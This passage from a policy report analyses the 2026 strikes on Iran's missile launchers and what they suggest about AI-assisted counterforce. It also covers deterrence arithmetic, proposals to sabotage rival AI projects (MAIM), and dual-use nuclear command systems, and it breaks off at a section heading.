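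The Pentagon relied heavily on launch rates. In *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying on 19 March that ballistic missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90 per cent. This does not mean that Iran had lost 90 per cent of its launchers, because launches would have fallen by the same amount if half the launchers had survived and each was firing a fifth as often. In mid-March, Mail.ru, a Russian news site, relayed a Bloomberg report that Iran was still firing about 21 ballistic missiles a day at targets in the Gulf. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Iran might be saving its launchers and using more drones.

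Estimates of Iran's launchers and missiles varied widely. QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran’s missile launchers*, a repost of a Times of Israel article, includes Israel's claim for March. In early April, Britzky and colleagues reported for CNN that US intelligence was less optimistic, while Ynet's *US intelligence* described what Israeli ministers had heard in a cabinet briefing. On 8 April, just after the ceasefire, Hegseth declared Iran's missile programme "functionally destroyed". Eight days later, the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Congress a very different assessment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*.

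The gap widened in May, when officials described classified assessments to two newspapers. The Washington Post's report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026), and the New York Times's appeared in the Oman Observer as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told senators that the published numbers were "not accurate". The November estimate comes from the Wall Street Journal, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

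| Date (2026) | Whose estimate | Launchers | Missiles | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **March** | Israel | About 60% of an estimated 470 destroyed or disabled | No figure | QOSHE |
| **Mid-March** | Two Western estimates | 60% destroyed | No figure | Mail.ru |
| **Early April** | US intelligence | About half intact, perhaps including buried ones | "A large number" | Britzky and colleagues |
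| **Early April** | Israel | 20–25% operational, leaving out buried ones | 300–400 ballistic missiles left | Britzky and colleagues; Ynet |
| **8 April** | Hegseth | "Depleted and decimated" | "Depleted and decimated" | Lopez |
| **16 April** | Defense Intelligence Agency | No figure | "Thousands of missiles and one-way attack UAVs" (drones) | The Spokesman-Review |
| **6 May** | President Trump | No figure | 18–19% left | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
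| **Early May** | US intelligence | 70–75% of the pre-war number left | About 70% of the pre-war stockpile left | The Philadelphia Inquirer; Oman Observer |
| **November** | US intelligence | No figure | 1,500–2,500 left | The Jerusalem Post |

Some of the disagreement about launchers comes from definitions. Israel left out launchers that it had trapped underground, while the American figure may have included them. If it did, the rise from about half in April to 70 or 75 per cent in May is harder to explain. Iran dug out many launchers during the ceasefire, but that would not have raised a figure that already included them. In that case, either Iran had repaired many damaged launchers or US analysts had decided that the earlier estimate of losses was too high.

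The estimates of Iran's remaining missiles conflict. An Israeli estimate put Iran's prewar stockpile at close to 2,500 ballistic missiles, and Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics counted at least 1,850 fired by mid-April. That leaves at most 650, even if the bombing destroyed none, which is consistent with what the Israeli ministers heard but not with the American figure of 70 per cent. To fire 1,850 missiles and still have 70 per cent of its stockpile, without replacing any, Iran would have needed more than 6,000 at the start. The American figure includes some cruise missiles, and the two countries may have counted different types of ballistic missile. If these differences don't explain the gap, at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

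New production cannot explain the November figure either. Bloomberg reported in November that Iran could build about 50 ballistic missiles a month. At that rate, it would have added only about 350 since the ceasefire, bringing the Israeli count to 750 at most. Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* says the estimates are uncertain because Iran uses several manufacturers, nobody outside knows how many missiles it can assemble from parts stored underground, and the size of the pre-war stockpile was uncertain. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

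### Fighting after the ceasefire

The November estimate also came after months of further fighting. Goel (2026), in *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'*, reports that the April ceasefire broke down in June. Iran attacked Israel on 7 June, Israel struck Iran the next morning, and the United States struck on 9 June after accusing Iran of shooting down an army helicopter. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June to allow 60 days of negotiations. According to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), US strikes resumed on 26 June and hit 80 targets on 8 July, when Trump said the ceasefire was over.

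Sources disagree about what happened next. Just Security reports that Trump announced another round of strikes on 2 August, while Goel reports that he cancelled a planned assault that day. Goel's version fits better with Trump's statement on 3 August that talks were under way. There was certainly fighting at the end of the month. Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Launches Missiles at US Air Bases in Jordan After US Strikes* (2026) reported that Iran said it had fired ballistic missiles at two air bases in Jordan after US strikes.

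Fighting eased in September and October, though attacks on shipping continued. On 9 November Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over". But in early December The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly* cited US officials describing the most intense fighting since the summer, much of it involving drones, merchant ships and Iranian air defences. The July strikes on 80 targets were far smaller than the spring campaign, so the first 38 days remain the best evidence on hunting launchers.

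### Why the attackers could not count what they had destroyed

A launcher believed to be in a bombed tunnel may be wrecked, trapped or untouched, or it may have left the day before. Just Security points out that an aircraft can destroy a building, but that it is much harder to confirm from the air or from space what was inside.

The United States and Israel had few bunker-busting bombs, so at many underground sites they tried to seal the entrances instead of destroying everything inside. This made the damage harder to judge, because a collapsed entrance looks like success in a satellite image but can be reopened. They also bombed bulldozers and other equipment that Iran could use to dig the entrances out. Even so, by early May US military intelligence judged that Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites and that these were at least partly working. Iran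 had also repaired some damaged missiles and finished others that were nearly complete when the war began.

i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, based on New York Times reporting, describes crews repairing or reactivating some launchers within hours of a strike. Iran had also dispersed its launchers and kept moving them between sites, and crews drove away after firing. An analyst could therefore count the same launcher twice at different sites, or record a hit on an empty shelter.

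The i24NEWS report adds that many of the sites the attackers hit probably contained dummies. Decoys can distort a damage estimate even if every bomb hits what the pilot aimed at. Suppose Iran had 470 launchers and 470 identical-looking decoys, and the attackers destroyed 282 of these objects. If they took them all for launchers, they would report destroying 60 per cent of the launchers. On average, though, half the objects would be decoys, so they would have destroyed 141 launchers, or 30 per cent, and left 70 per cent intact. The example shows that decoys alone could account for a gap of that size, but its match with the American estimate in May doesn't show that they did, because the number of decoys is invented.

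The attackers also needed to know how many launchers Iran had started with. Destroying 282 real launchers would be a 60 per cent loss if Iran had started with 470, but a 47 per cent loss if it had started with 600.

The coalition that hunted Iraqi Scuds in 1991 had no confirmed kills. The 2026 attackers probably did much better, since even the US intelligence reports in May implied that Iran had lost at least a quarter of its launchers. Those reports are wartime estimates, which a later survey might revise up or down.

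### Would nuclear forces survive a similar hunt?

If Iran's missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the campaign would have failed as a disarming strike on its first day. Such a strike would have to destroy nearly all of the launchers within hours. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, yet the Revolutionary Guards fired missiles at Israel and US bases the same day. Even by Israel's count, at least 94 launchers were still operational after five weeks. If the attackers disabled between 25 and 60 per cent of the launchers in 38 days, they removed only about 0.8 to 2.4 per cent of the remaining launchers each day.

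Iran kept retaliating after its leaders were killed, partly because it had planned for their loss. After its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, it adopted what it called a "mosaic" defence, which gave regional commanders more power to act on their own. A nuclear-armed state could copy this, but it would have to trust more people with the authority to start a nuclear war.

Russia and China would also be harder to attack than Iran because their air defences are much stronger. Iran's launchers revealed their positions whenever they fired, whereas a launcher held back for nuclear retaliation would not reveal its position by firing before the attack.

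But a nuclear attacker could also do more than the United States and Israel did in this campaign. They spread their effort across headquarters, air defences, ships and factories, because they had weeks to work through their targets and did not have to destroy every launcher in the first hour. A state attempting a disarming strike would concentrate on its opponent's nuclear forces from the start. It could use nuclear weapons to collapse tunnels, or to cover the whole area where a launcher might be, so a shortage of bunker-busting bombs would matter much less.

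Surprise could also make a large difference. Iran had spent months preparing for another war, whereas Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrison in peacetime. An attack that caught the launchers there would avoid much of the search.

A buried launcher that takes two weeks to dig out can't take part in immediate retaliation, so Israel had good reason to leave it out of its count. The attacker could use those two weeks to strike again, and its missile defences would face fewer missiles at a time. But if the launcher is dug out, its missile can still destroy a city, so the American way of counting is safer for a government deciding whether to attack.

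The campaign is therefore strong evidence that conventional bombing can't disarm a prepared country with hundreds of launchers and a large tunnel network, but much weaker evidence about a surprise nuclear attack on a country with only a few dozen launchers.

### Practice for counterforce

The White House presented the campaign as a conventional one. Its spokesperson Anna Kelly said that it had destroyed "the conventional shield" Iran wanted around a nuclear programme, a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*. Yet the forces involved practised most of what a nuclear counterforce strike would require:

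- Finding targets at short notice. Caine said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they appeared after the aircraft had taken off. To hit them, crews and analysts had to run most of the six-step chain, from detection to strike, while the target might still be moving.
- Combining sensors. Central Command's list of equipment includes U-2 and RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, MQ-9 drones and aircraft that relay communications.
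- Attacking command systems. By Caine's count, US forces destroyed more than 2,000 command and control sites, in addition to the strikes on Iran's leaders.
- Intercepting what survived. The United States used more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors during the war. Damage limitation in a nuclear war would rely on the same mix of strikes and interceptors.

The B-2 and B-52 bombers that took part can also carry nuclear weapons. Planners rationed bunker-busting bombs to save them for possible wars with North Korea and China, both of which have nuclear-armed missiles.

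The campaign did not test the tasks specific to a disarming strike, such as tracking a whole missile force in peacetime. It also used up weapons quickly, including about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, about as many as remained in the American stockpile. A longer conventional campaign against a larger country would run short of such weapons early.

Analysts can also use failures, such as a tunnel that reopened or a "launcher" that turned out to be a dummy, as corrected examples to improve target-finding software. Other countries can learn from the same failures how to hide their launchers better. Iran's experience suggests building spare tunnel entrances and keeping digging equipment somewhere safe. These countries also have to consider what the United States may have learned. During the April ceasefire, Hegseth told Iran's leaders that the United States knew what they were moving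 and where. The intelligence reports in May gave good reason to doubt his claim, but a Chinese or North Korean officer responsible for mobile launchers couldn't be sure that Hegseth was bluffing.

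## How uncertainty about counterforce affects deterrence

When neither side can tell whether American sensors could follow China's mobile launchers, a Chinese officer worries about losing them and an American planner worries that a strike would miss some. The same uncertainty pushes their governments in opposite directions.

### Two kinds of doubt

Doubt about whether a disarming strike would work restrains a potential attacker, because any missile that survives may land on one of its cities. But a government becomes alarmed when it doubts that its own forces would survive such a strike, and it then has reason to scatter its missiles, fire them early or let more people launch them.

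An attacker's doubt that a first strike would succeed and a defender's doubt that its forces would survive can grow at the same time, because the two governments rarely have the same information and plan for the same case. The attacker's planners have to promise their president that there will be no retaliation, so they think mostly about the launchers the image-recognition software might miss, while the defender's planners have to promise retaliation and think about the launchers it might find. AI can make both less sure of themselves because it improves decoys as well as image recognition.

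| | Defender confident that its forces would survive | Defender doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker doubtful that a strike would work** | Neither side gains by moving first | A deliberate strike is unlikely, but the defender may make its forces quicker to fire |
| **Attacker confident** | The defender takes no precautions and may stand firm in a crisis when it should back down | Each side has reason to move first |

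### Twenty hidden launchers

Suppose the defender has 20 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 36 per cent. If the chance against each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 per cent. The improvement reduces the average number of surviving launchers by less than one, but it makes destroying all of them more likely than not.

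Shared errors make complete success more likely. If all 20 attacks succeed or fail together, the chance of destroying the whole force is 95 per cent, the same as the chance of destroying one launcher.

Shared errors also limit how confident a planner can be. Suppose trials suggest a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, but the planner thinks there is a one in ten chance that the whole scheme has a flaw the trials couldn't reveal. The chance of destroying all 20 then falls from 82 to about 74 per cent, and better tracking of individual launchers could not raise it above 90 per cent.

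### What a first strike would have to be worth

These odds matter to a leader only in combination with what the strike could gain and what failure would cost. A simple formula for this comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. For comparison, Tan includes a short model of a nuclear standoff with four quantities:

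π = the chance that a first strike succeeds

V = what the attacker gains if it does

D = the damage the attacker suffers from retaliation if it doesn't

I = the cost of attacking, paid either way

On average, attacking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. Tan sets the value of waiting at about zero, because a state that waits survives and keeps what it has. The attacker is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives the smallest gain that would justify a strike:

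V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The table uses D = 1,000 and I = 1. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparison between rows matters.

| Chance against each of 20 launchers | Chance of destroying all (π) | Gain needed (V*) |
|---|---|---|
| **95%, independent** | 36% | 1,792 |
| **99%, independent** | 82% | 224 |
| **99%, with a one-in-ten chance of a shared flaw** | 74% | 360 |
| **95%, all succeed or fail together** | 95% | 54 |

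If the chance of destroying each launcher rises by four percentage points, the required gain falls to about an eighth of what it was. The defender could restore the old threshold by threatening about eight times as much damage, which is hard for a state that already threatens to destroy cities. It could also expand from 20 launchers to about 102, since 0.99 to the power of 102 is again about 36 per cent. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, uses limits on missile numbers to show how concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice on disarmament. If a state needs a certain number of its missiles to survive a first strike, a low limit on both sides may be more dangerous than a high one.

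These results depend heavily on the model's simplifications. The model counts the attacker's loss as 1,000 whether one launcher survives or all 20 do. This makes a strike that succeeds or fails as a whole look very attractive, because such a strike rarely fails and the model ignores how much worse its failures are. If damage instead rose in proportion to the number of survivors, shared errors would not change the average damage, because at 95 per cent an average of one launcher in 20 survives whether or not errors are shared.

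The model also assumes that leaders are risk-neutral, so that a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 50. Uncertainty about the odds does not by itself deter such a leader. Someone who thinks the figure for each launcher is equally likely to be 95 or 99 per cent averages the two results, which gives π = 59 per cent and a threshold of about 702. Real leaders would probably be more cautious than the model assumes when the possible loss includes their own capital.

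### How much doubt is enough

The American deterrence theorists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis thought that even a little doubt about the success of a first strike was enough to deter it. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz argued that deterring an attack is easy because an attacker would have to be sure of destroying essentially all of the other side's nuclear weapons, and no sensible leader could be. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small chance of it should make leaders cautious.

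Rearranging Tan's formula gives the chance of success an attacker would need as (D + I) / (D + V). If the attacker would gain 100 from success and lose 1,000 from retaliation, it needs a 91 per cent chance of destroying every launcher. If it would lose 10,000, it needs a 99 per cent chance, which means a 99.95 per cent chance against each of 20 launchers. Waltz and Jervis's argument is therefore strong when an attacker would lose far more from retaliation than it could gain. This is true of most disputes between nuclear-armed states, but it may not be true when a leader expects to lose everything by waiting.

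In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control specialist, modelled a first strike on China's nuclear forces and found that the country's ability to retaliate had never been assured. Chinese leaders seem to have accepted this because an attacker could not be sure of success either. Their experience is evidence that a government can live for decades with serious doubt about its own forces.

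China has since built many more silos, possibly because its leaders no longer think uncertain retaliation is enough. Other reasons could include prestige and a wish to deter American intervention in a regional war. But the formula shows why a state in China's position might want to expand. The attacker's doubt protects a small force only while the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is well below 100 percent, and the defender can't observe that chance.

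### Fear of the other side's fear

The least realistic assumption in the formula is that waiting is safe. In a crisis, a government may think that its opponent is about to strike. Let p be the chance of that, and suppose that being struck first would also cost 1,000. Waiting is then worth −1,000p, and the gain needed to justify an attack becomes:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D − 1,000p) / π

If a government has an 82 per cent chance of a successful strike and sees a 10 per cent chance of being hit, the threshold falls from 224 to about 102. If it sees an 18 per cent chance of being hit, the threshold falls to zero, and it would attack even if it had nothing to gain except safety. With a 36 per cent chance of success, the threshold would not fall to zero until the government saw a 64 per cent chance of being hit.

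A defender's fear that it might lose its launchers can weaken the attacker's restraint. That fear gives the defender a reason to fire early. The attacker knows this, so it becomes more afraid of being hit and has more reason to attack at once. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether two rational players who understood the problem could still fall victim to it.

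Suppose that each government has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus half a percentage point for every percentage point of risk it sees that the other will attack. The chance of attack by each side rises from 5 per cent to 7.5, then to 8.75, and levels off at 10. If each government instead adds nine tenths of a point, the chance levels off at 50 per cent. The increase comes entirely from the governments' greater sensitivity to each other, which is typical of states with vulnerable forces, and not from any change in their own reasons for attacking.

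Warning systems can't remove the problem. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling notes that a system may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. More money can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, guarding more strictly against one generally makes the other more likely. A frightened government will prefer to risk a false alarm, which gives its opponent more to fear. Schelling's remedy, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, is a force that can survive an attack, because it protects against false alarms and pre-emption as well as deliberate aggression. A government with such a force can wait to see whether a suspected weapon explodes before it responds.

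### Secret capabilities

The defender's doubt depends heavily on what the attacker lets it know. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long examine how states decide whether to reveal a secret military capability. Revealing it may bring political influence that secrecy cannot, but the rival may then find a countermeasure and make the capability less effective in war. Green and Long find that in long peacetime competitions, states are more willing to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. Most earlier writers thought that states would nearly always choose secrecy.

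By this reasoning, the owner of software that finds mobile launchers should usually hide how it works. A rival who learned which features gave its launchers away could change its camouflage netting or driving routines within weeks. Hinting at a capability is less risky than explaining it. When Hegseth told Iran's leaders that the United States knew what they were moving, he gave them no details that would help them hide it.

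CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* gives three reasons a state might disclose a secret capability during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. In each case, the state is trying to get its rival to back down. But if the capability threatens the rival's nuclear forces, disclosure may also persuade the rival that it has to use its missiles soon.

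Attacks on command networks are even harder to use as a threat. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, 2017) argues that a cyberattack on a nuclear command system works only while it is secret, because a target who learns of the weakness can repair it. The attacker may therefore be confident of winning while the target, unaware of the weakness, is just as confident that it can retaliate. Neither backs down, and the crisis can end in war, though it might have been settled if both sides had known of the weakness.

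A defender that knows about a counterforce threat may become too quick to fire, while one that doesn't may take risks it would otherwise avoid. AI could cause both problems. China knows that the United States is working on better image analysis, so it has reason to worry. But it may not see the software improve, so it may worry too much for years and then too little when the software starts to work.

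### Does fear lead to faster triggers?

Many warnings about AI and nuclear war are based on the assumption that a government will respond to the fear that an adversary might be able to disarm it by adopting launch on warning, delegating launch authority or building a larger arsenal. This is plausible, but each of these measures addresses only part of the threat, and the government has other options.

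| Response | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch on warning** | Missiles aimed at silos and garrisons | Attacks that warning sensors don't detect | War caused by a false alarm |
| **Delegated launch authority** | The death of leaders and loss of communications | The launchers themselves | Unauthorised launch |
| **More or different weapons** | Strikes on launchers, and missile defences | The command system | An arms race |
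| **Dispersal, decoys and back-up communications** | Some of each | A breakthrough that defeats them all at once | Movements that look like preparation for an attack |

Launch on warning is tempting because it can deter an attack even if the government might not carry it out. In the example of 20 launchers, suppose that the attacker has an 82 per cent chance of success if the defender waits, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defender would fire in time. The attacker's overall chance of success falls to 57 per cent, and the gain it needs to justify attacking rises from 224 to about 748, even though the defender has bought no more launchers. But the formula covers only the attacker's decision, so it leaves out the policy's main danger, which is that the defender could start a nuclear war by mistake.

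States might also respond to specific fears. Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the US president's sole authority to order a launch creates a single point of failure. If AI-guided drones made assassination easier, the United States might give launch authority to more people. They also suggest that more nuclear states might build dead-hand systems, which fire unless someone regularly sends a coded order not to. At the extreme, a weak state could threaten to wreck the climate by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent.

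Goldstein and Salib don't think any of this is inevitable, because they doubt that AI could disarm a major nuclear power. The weapons use fairly simple technology and are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable.

The danger may also come from conventional war. Horowitz describes how AI could speed up the fighting until leaders fear losing before they have time to think, which would make launch on warning and delegation more attractive. He also gives reasons to doubt this. Nuclear war plans already allow for fast and disastrous conventional defeats. Militaries want reliable weapons, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Faster detection could even give leaders more time to think.

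The historical record is mixed on whether fear of attack leads governments to loosen control of their forces. When Soviet submarines came unusually close in 1978, the United States dispersed its bombers but did not delegate launch authority. Iran did give its regional commanders more freedom after the war of June 2025, but it had no nuclear weapons to lose control of. China kept tight central control over a vulnerable nuclear force for decades. Fear alone therefore seems too weak to explain why a government adopts a hair trigger. The government probably also has to believe that an attack is likely and imminent, and that dispersal and hiding won't be enough.

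A government that is short of time may choose to launch on warning or delegate launch authority, even if it would prefer something safer, because neither requires new submarines or warheads. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry about secret breakthroughs that would prevent the United States from responding to an attack. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. An opponent's software could improve many times in that period.

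Generous and colleagues would rather prepare a variety of weapons, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed and that don't share the weaknesses of its current forces. This is a good answer to shared errors, because weapons that hide in some other way could survive a breakthrough that exposes every existing launcher. They admit that it could start a destabilising arms race. An opponent would see new weapons that could be used against it, and would have to trust the American explanation for them.

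### Horowitz's hypothesis

Horowitz hypothesizes that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. He suggests that this confidence may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear functions. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may see their forces as highly vulnerable, could find automation more tempting.

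Militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear operations, and Horowitz says it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about its effects. The American example fits the hypothesis, but it is equally consistent with officials being cautious because they thought the software was unreliable.

Doubt about its second strike does not easily explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and missile submarines at sea, yet it has shown more interest in these weapons than the United States has. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that authoritarian rulers may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Either explanation could be right, but each adds a cause other than confidence in a second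 strike. A good test would track whether one country became more willing to automate after its forces became more vulnerable.

Horowitz argues that people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. He expects the greatest danger in the period of overconfidence, when a military might rely on software for early warning or take risks in a crisis because it believes AI has improved its surveillance. Hype is especially dangerous for counterforce because it can reduce an attacker's doubt that a strike would work while increasing the defender's doubt that its forces would survive. An attacker who believes in a tool that doesn't work might strike and fail, and a defender who believes in it might fire early for no reason.

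### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A government that fears a future disarming capability could also try to stop its rival from developing one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Among other dangers, they fear that it could locate mobile launchers and submarines at sea. States would therefore threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner a monopoly on such power, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

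MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say so explicitly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The sabotage would come before any attack and target a data centre rather than a missile. It would start with limited steps and become more severe if the rival carried on. MAIM therefore fails separation by trigger, even though its purpose is to protect the ability to retaliate.

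Tan's main model helps explain why someone might want to threaten sabotage. In a nuclear standoff, the side that waits avoids the catastrophe, so a larger D discourages attack. In the race to AGI, a catastrophe caused by the winner's AI would hit both sides, so D appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If the loser gets nothing, the threshold for going first is I/π, where π is now the chance that the AI turns out safe. With I = 1 and π = 82 per cent, the threshold is about 1.2. Sabotage would add a cost that falls only on the state that races ahead, so that cost would not cancel out.

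The threat of sabotage might still be too weak to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and risk the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection that would otherwise go into research. This is a reasonable argument that the threat could slow a rival down, which is a weaker claim than that it would deter one.

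The proposal also needs a clear point at which to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as that point, when a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. They expect that stage to take months or years to produce superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, answer that a state could approach any such line in small steps, and that outsiders may not be able to tell how close it is. Progress in AI, unlike a nuclear attack, is not a single, unmistakable event. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that vague threats can deter, as they seem to deter large cyberattacks on American infrastructure. But a vague threat to strike first reassures the target less than a vague threat to strike back, because the target can't be sure that good behaviour will keep it safe.

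Sabotage might lead to the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easier to stop than Mazarr suggests, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

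Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that the prediction can fail at any of the three steps, even if each is more likely than not.

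Delaney doubts the first step mainly because even superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. An attack might still leave dozens of warheads. If Chinese leaders believed that, they would have much less reason to risk a war over a data centre. If they were unsure, the fear that leads to launch on warning could also lead to sabotage, and years earlier, when they knew even less about what the rival's AI would be able to do.

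A model described in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports the idea that sabotage is a natural outcome. In the model, the race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. If the two countries play once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would give both the highest growth. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation easier to sustain.

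Some of the critics would rather make both sides harder to hurt. Mazarr argues that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war because neither could launch a successful first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making a first strike the basis of stability. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and harden their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

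Protecting AI projects conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on their staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably warn that hardening a data centre could itself look like a drastic escalation. A protected project would be harder to attack in a panic, but if its software could one day find Chinese launchers, China would see the protection as a shield for a future counterforce weapon. Protecting nuclear forces doesn't have this drawback, provided that they can't be used to disarm the other side. More decoys, quieter submarines and extra communication links would make a rival's AI less frightening, and they would work whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

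## Sensors, models and command systems that serve both roles

Many of the sensors and programs in nuclear command reveal where a rival's missiles are, unlike protective measures such as decoys. Using separate systems for retaliatory and counterforce roles would keep that information away from anyone planning a counterforce strike. The United States has built something close to the opposite, as most of its NC3 systems also support conventional missions, according to Saltini and colleagues.

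### One missile launch, followed through the system

Suppose that a mobile launcher abroad fires a ballistic missile. Saltini and colleagues worked from open sources, and had to infer some details because much of the system is secret. In their account, the data would pass through five stages:

1. An infrared satellite detects the heat of the missile's exhaust, and a different kind of sensor, such as a ground radar, confirms the launch.
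2. Decision-support software calculates where and when the missile will land, checks the track against intelligence in case the alarm is false, and shows commanders their options.
3. Targeting software adds the new information to a database of possible targets and re-ranks them by threat, importance and current position.
4. Once commanders approve the changes, data links carry the new targets to submarines, ships and other forces.
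5. After a strike, satellites and aircraft record the results, and the ranking begins again.

Every stage has some use in both roles:

| Stage | Use in retaliation | Use in a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Shows that an attack is under way and where it came from | Shows which launchers have left their garrisons |
| **Decision support** | Compares the replies still available | Compares the results of attacking now and waiting |
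| **Targeting** | Drops empty silos and adds launchers that have not fired | Lists every missile while all are still loaded |
| **Transmission** | Carries orders over a damaged network | Carries orders over an intact one |
| **Reassessment** | Shows whether a second reply is needed | Shows which missiles could still be fired in reply |

The roles are easiest to separate at the first stage. An infrared satellite detects missiles by their exhaust, so it can't find one that hasn't been fired. The satellite still has some counterforce use, because software can trace a missile's path back to the launcher as well as forward to the target. Strategic warning also includes spotting unusual military activity, such as launchers leaving their garrisons, which requires watching the garrisons every day.

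The two roles have merged by the third stage, because the database holds the locations of enemy forces whatever the reason for collecting them. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, made "adaptive nuclear planning" an essential function of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Saltini and colleagues expect AI to generate and re-rank strike options continuously, whereas older planning software relied on fixed flight profiles. Planners could use the same program to prepare a first strike.

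### Why retaliation needs current information

A state that retaliates only against industry can use a target list that is years old. The US list must also cover nuclear forces an attacker has held back, and that part goes out of date as soon as the attacker fires.

Suppose an attacker has 100 silos and has emptied 50 of them. The victim has 60 warheads left to fire at the silos, each with the 81 per cent chance of success used in the earlier example. If planners don't know which silos are empty, they can only pick 60 of the 100 at random. About 30 warheads will go to loaded silos and destroy about 24 missiles. If planners know which silos are loaded, they can aim one warhead at each of the 50 and a second at ten of them, and destroy about 42 missiles.

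Information about mobile launchers goes out of date even faster, and the attacker will try to destroy the sensors that could update it. The victim therefore has to track launchers in peacetime, as the owner of the "retaliation-only" satellites does, and would be wise to store copies of the launchers' locations in several places.

Working out which of a country's own weapons survived an attack is much closer to pure retaliation. Hays points out that the United States would have to do this for its submarines, silos and bombers, and that AI could help by combining satellite and radar data with intercepted signals. A program limited to American forces would give planners no information about the enemy's. But the same methods work on foreign forces, so that limit would depend on what data the program received.

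### AI in US nuclear command in 2026

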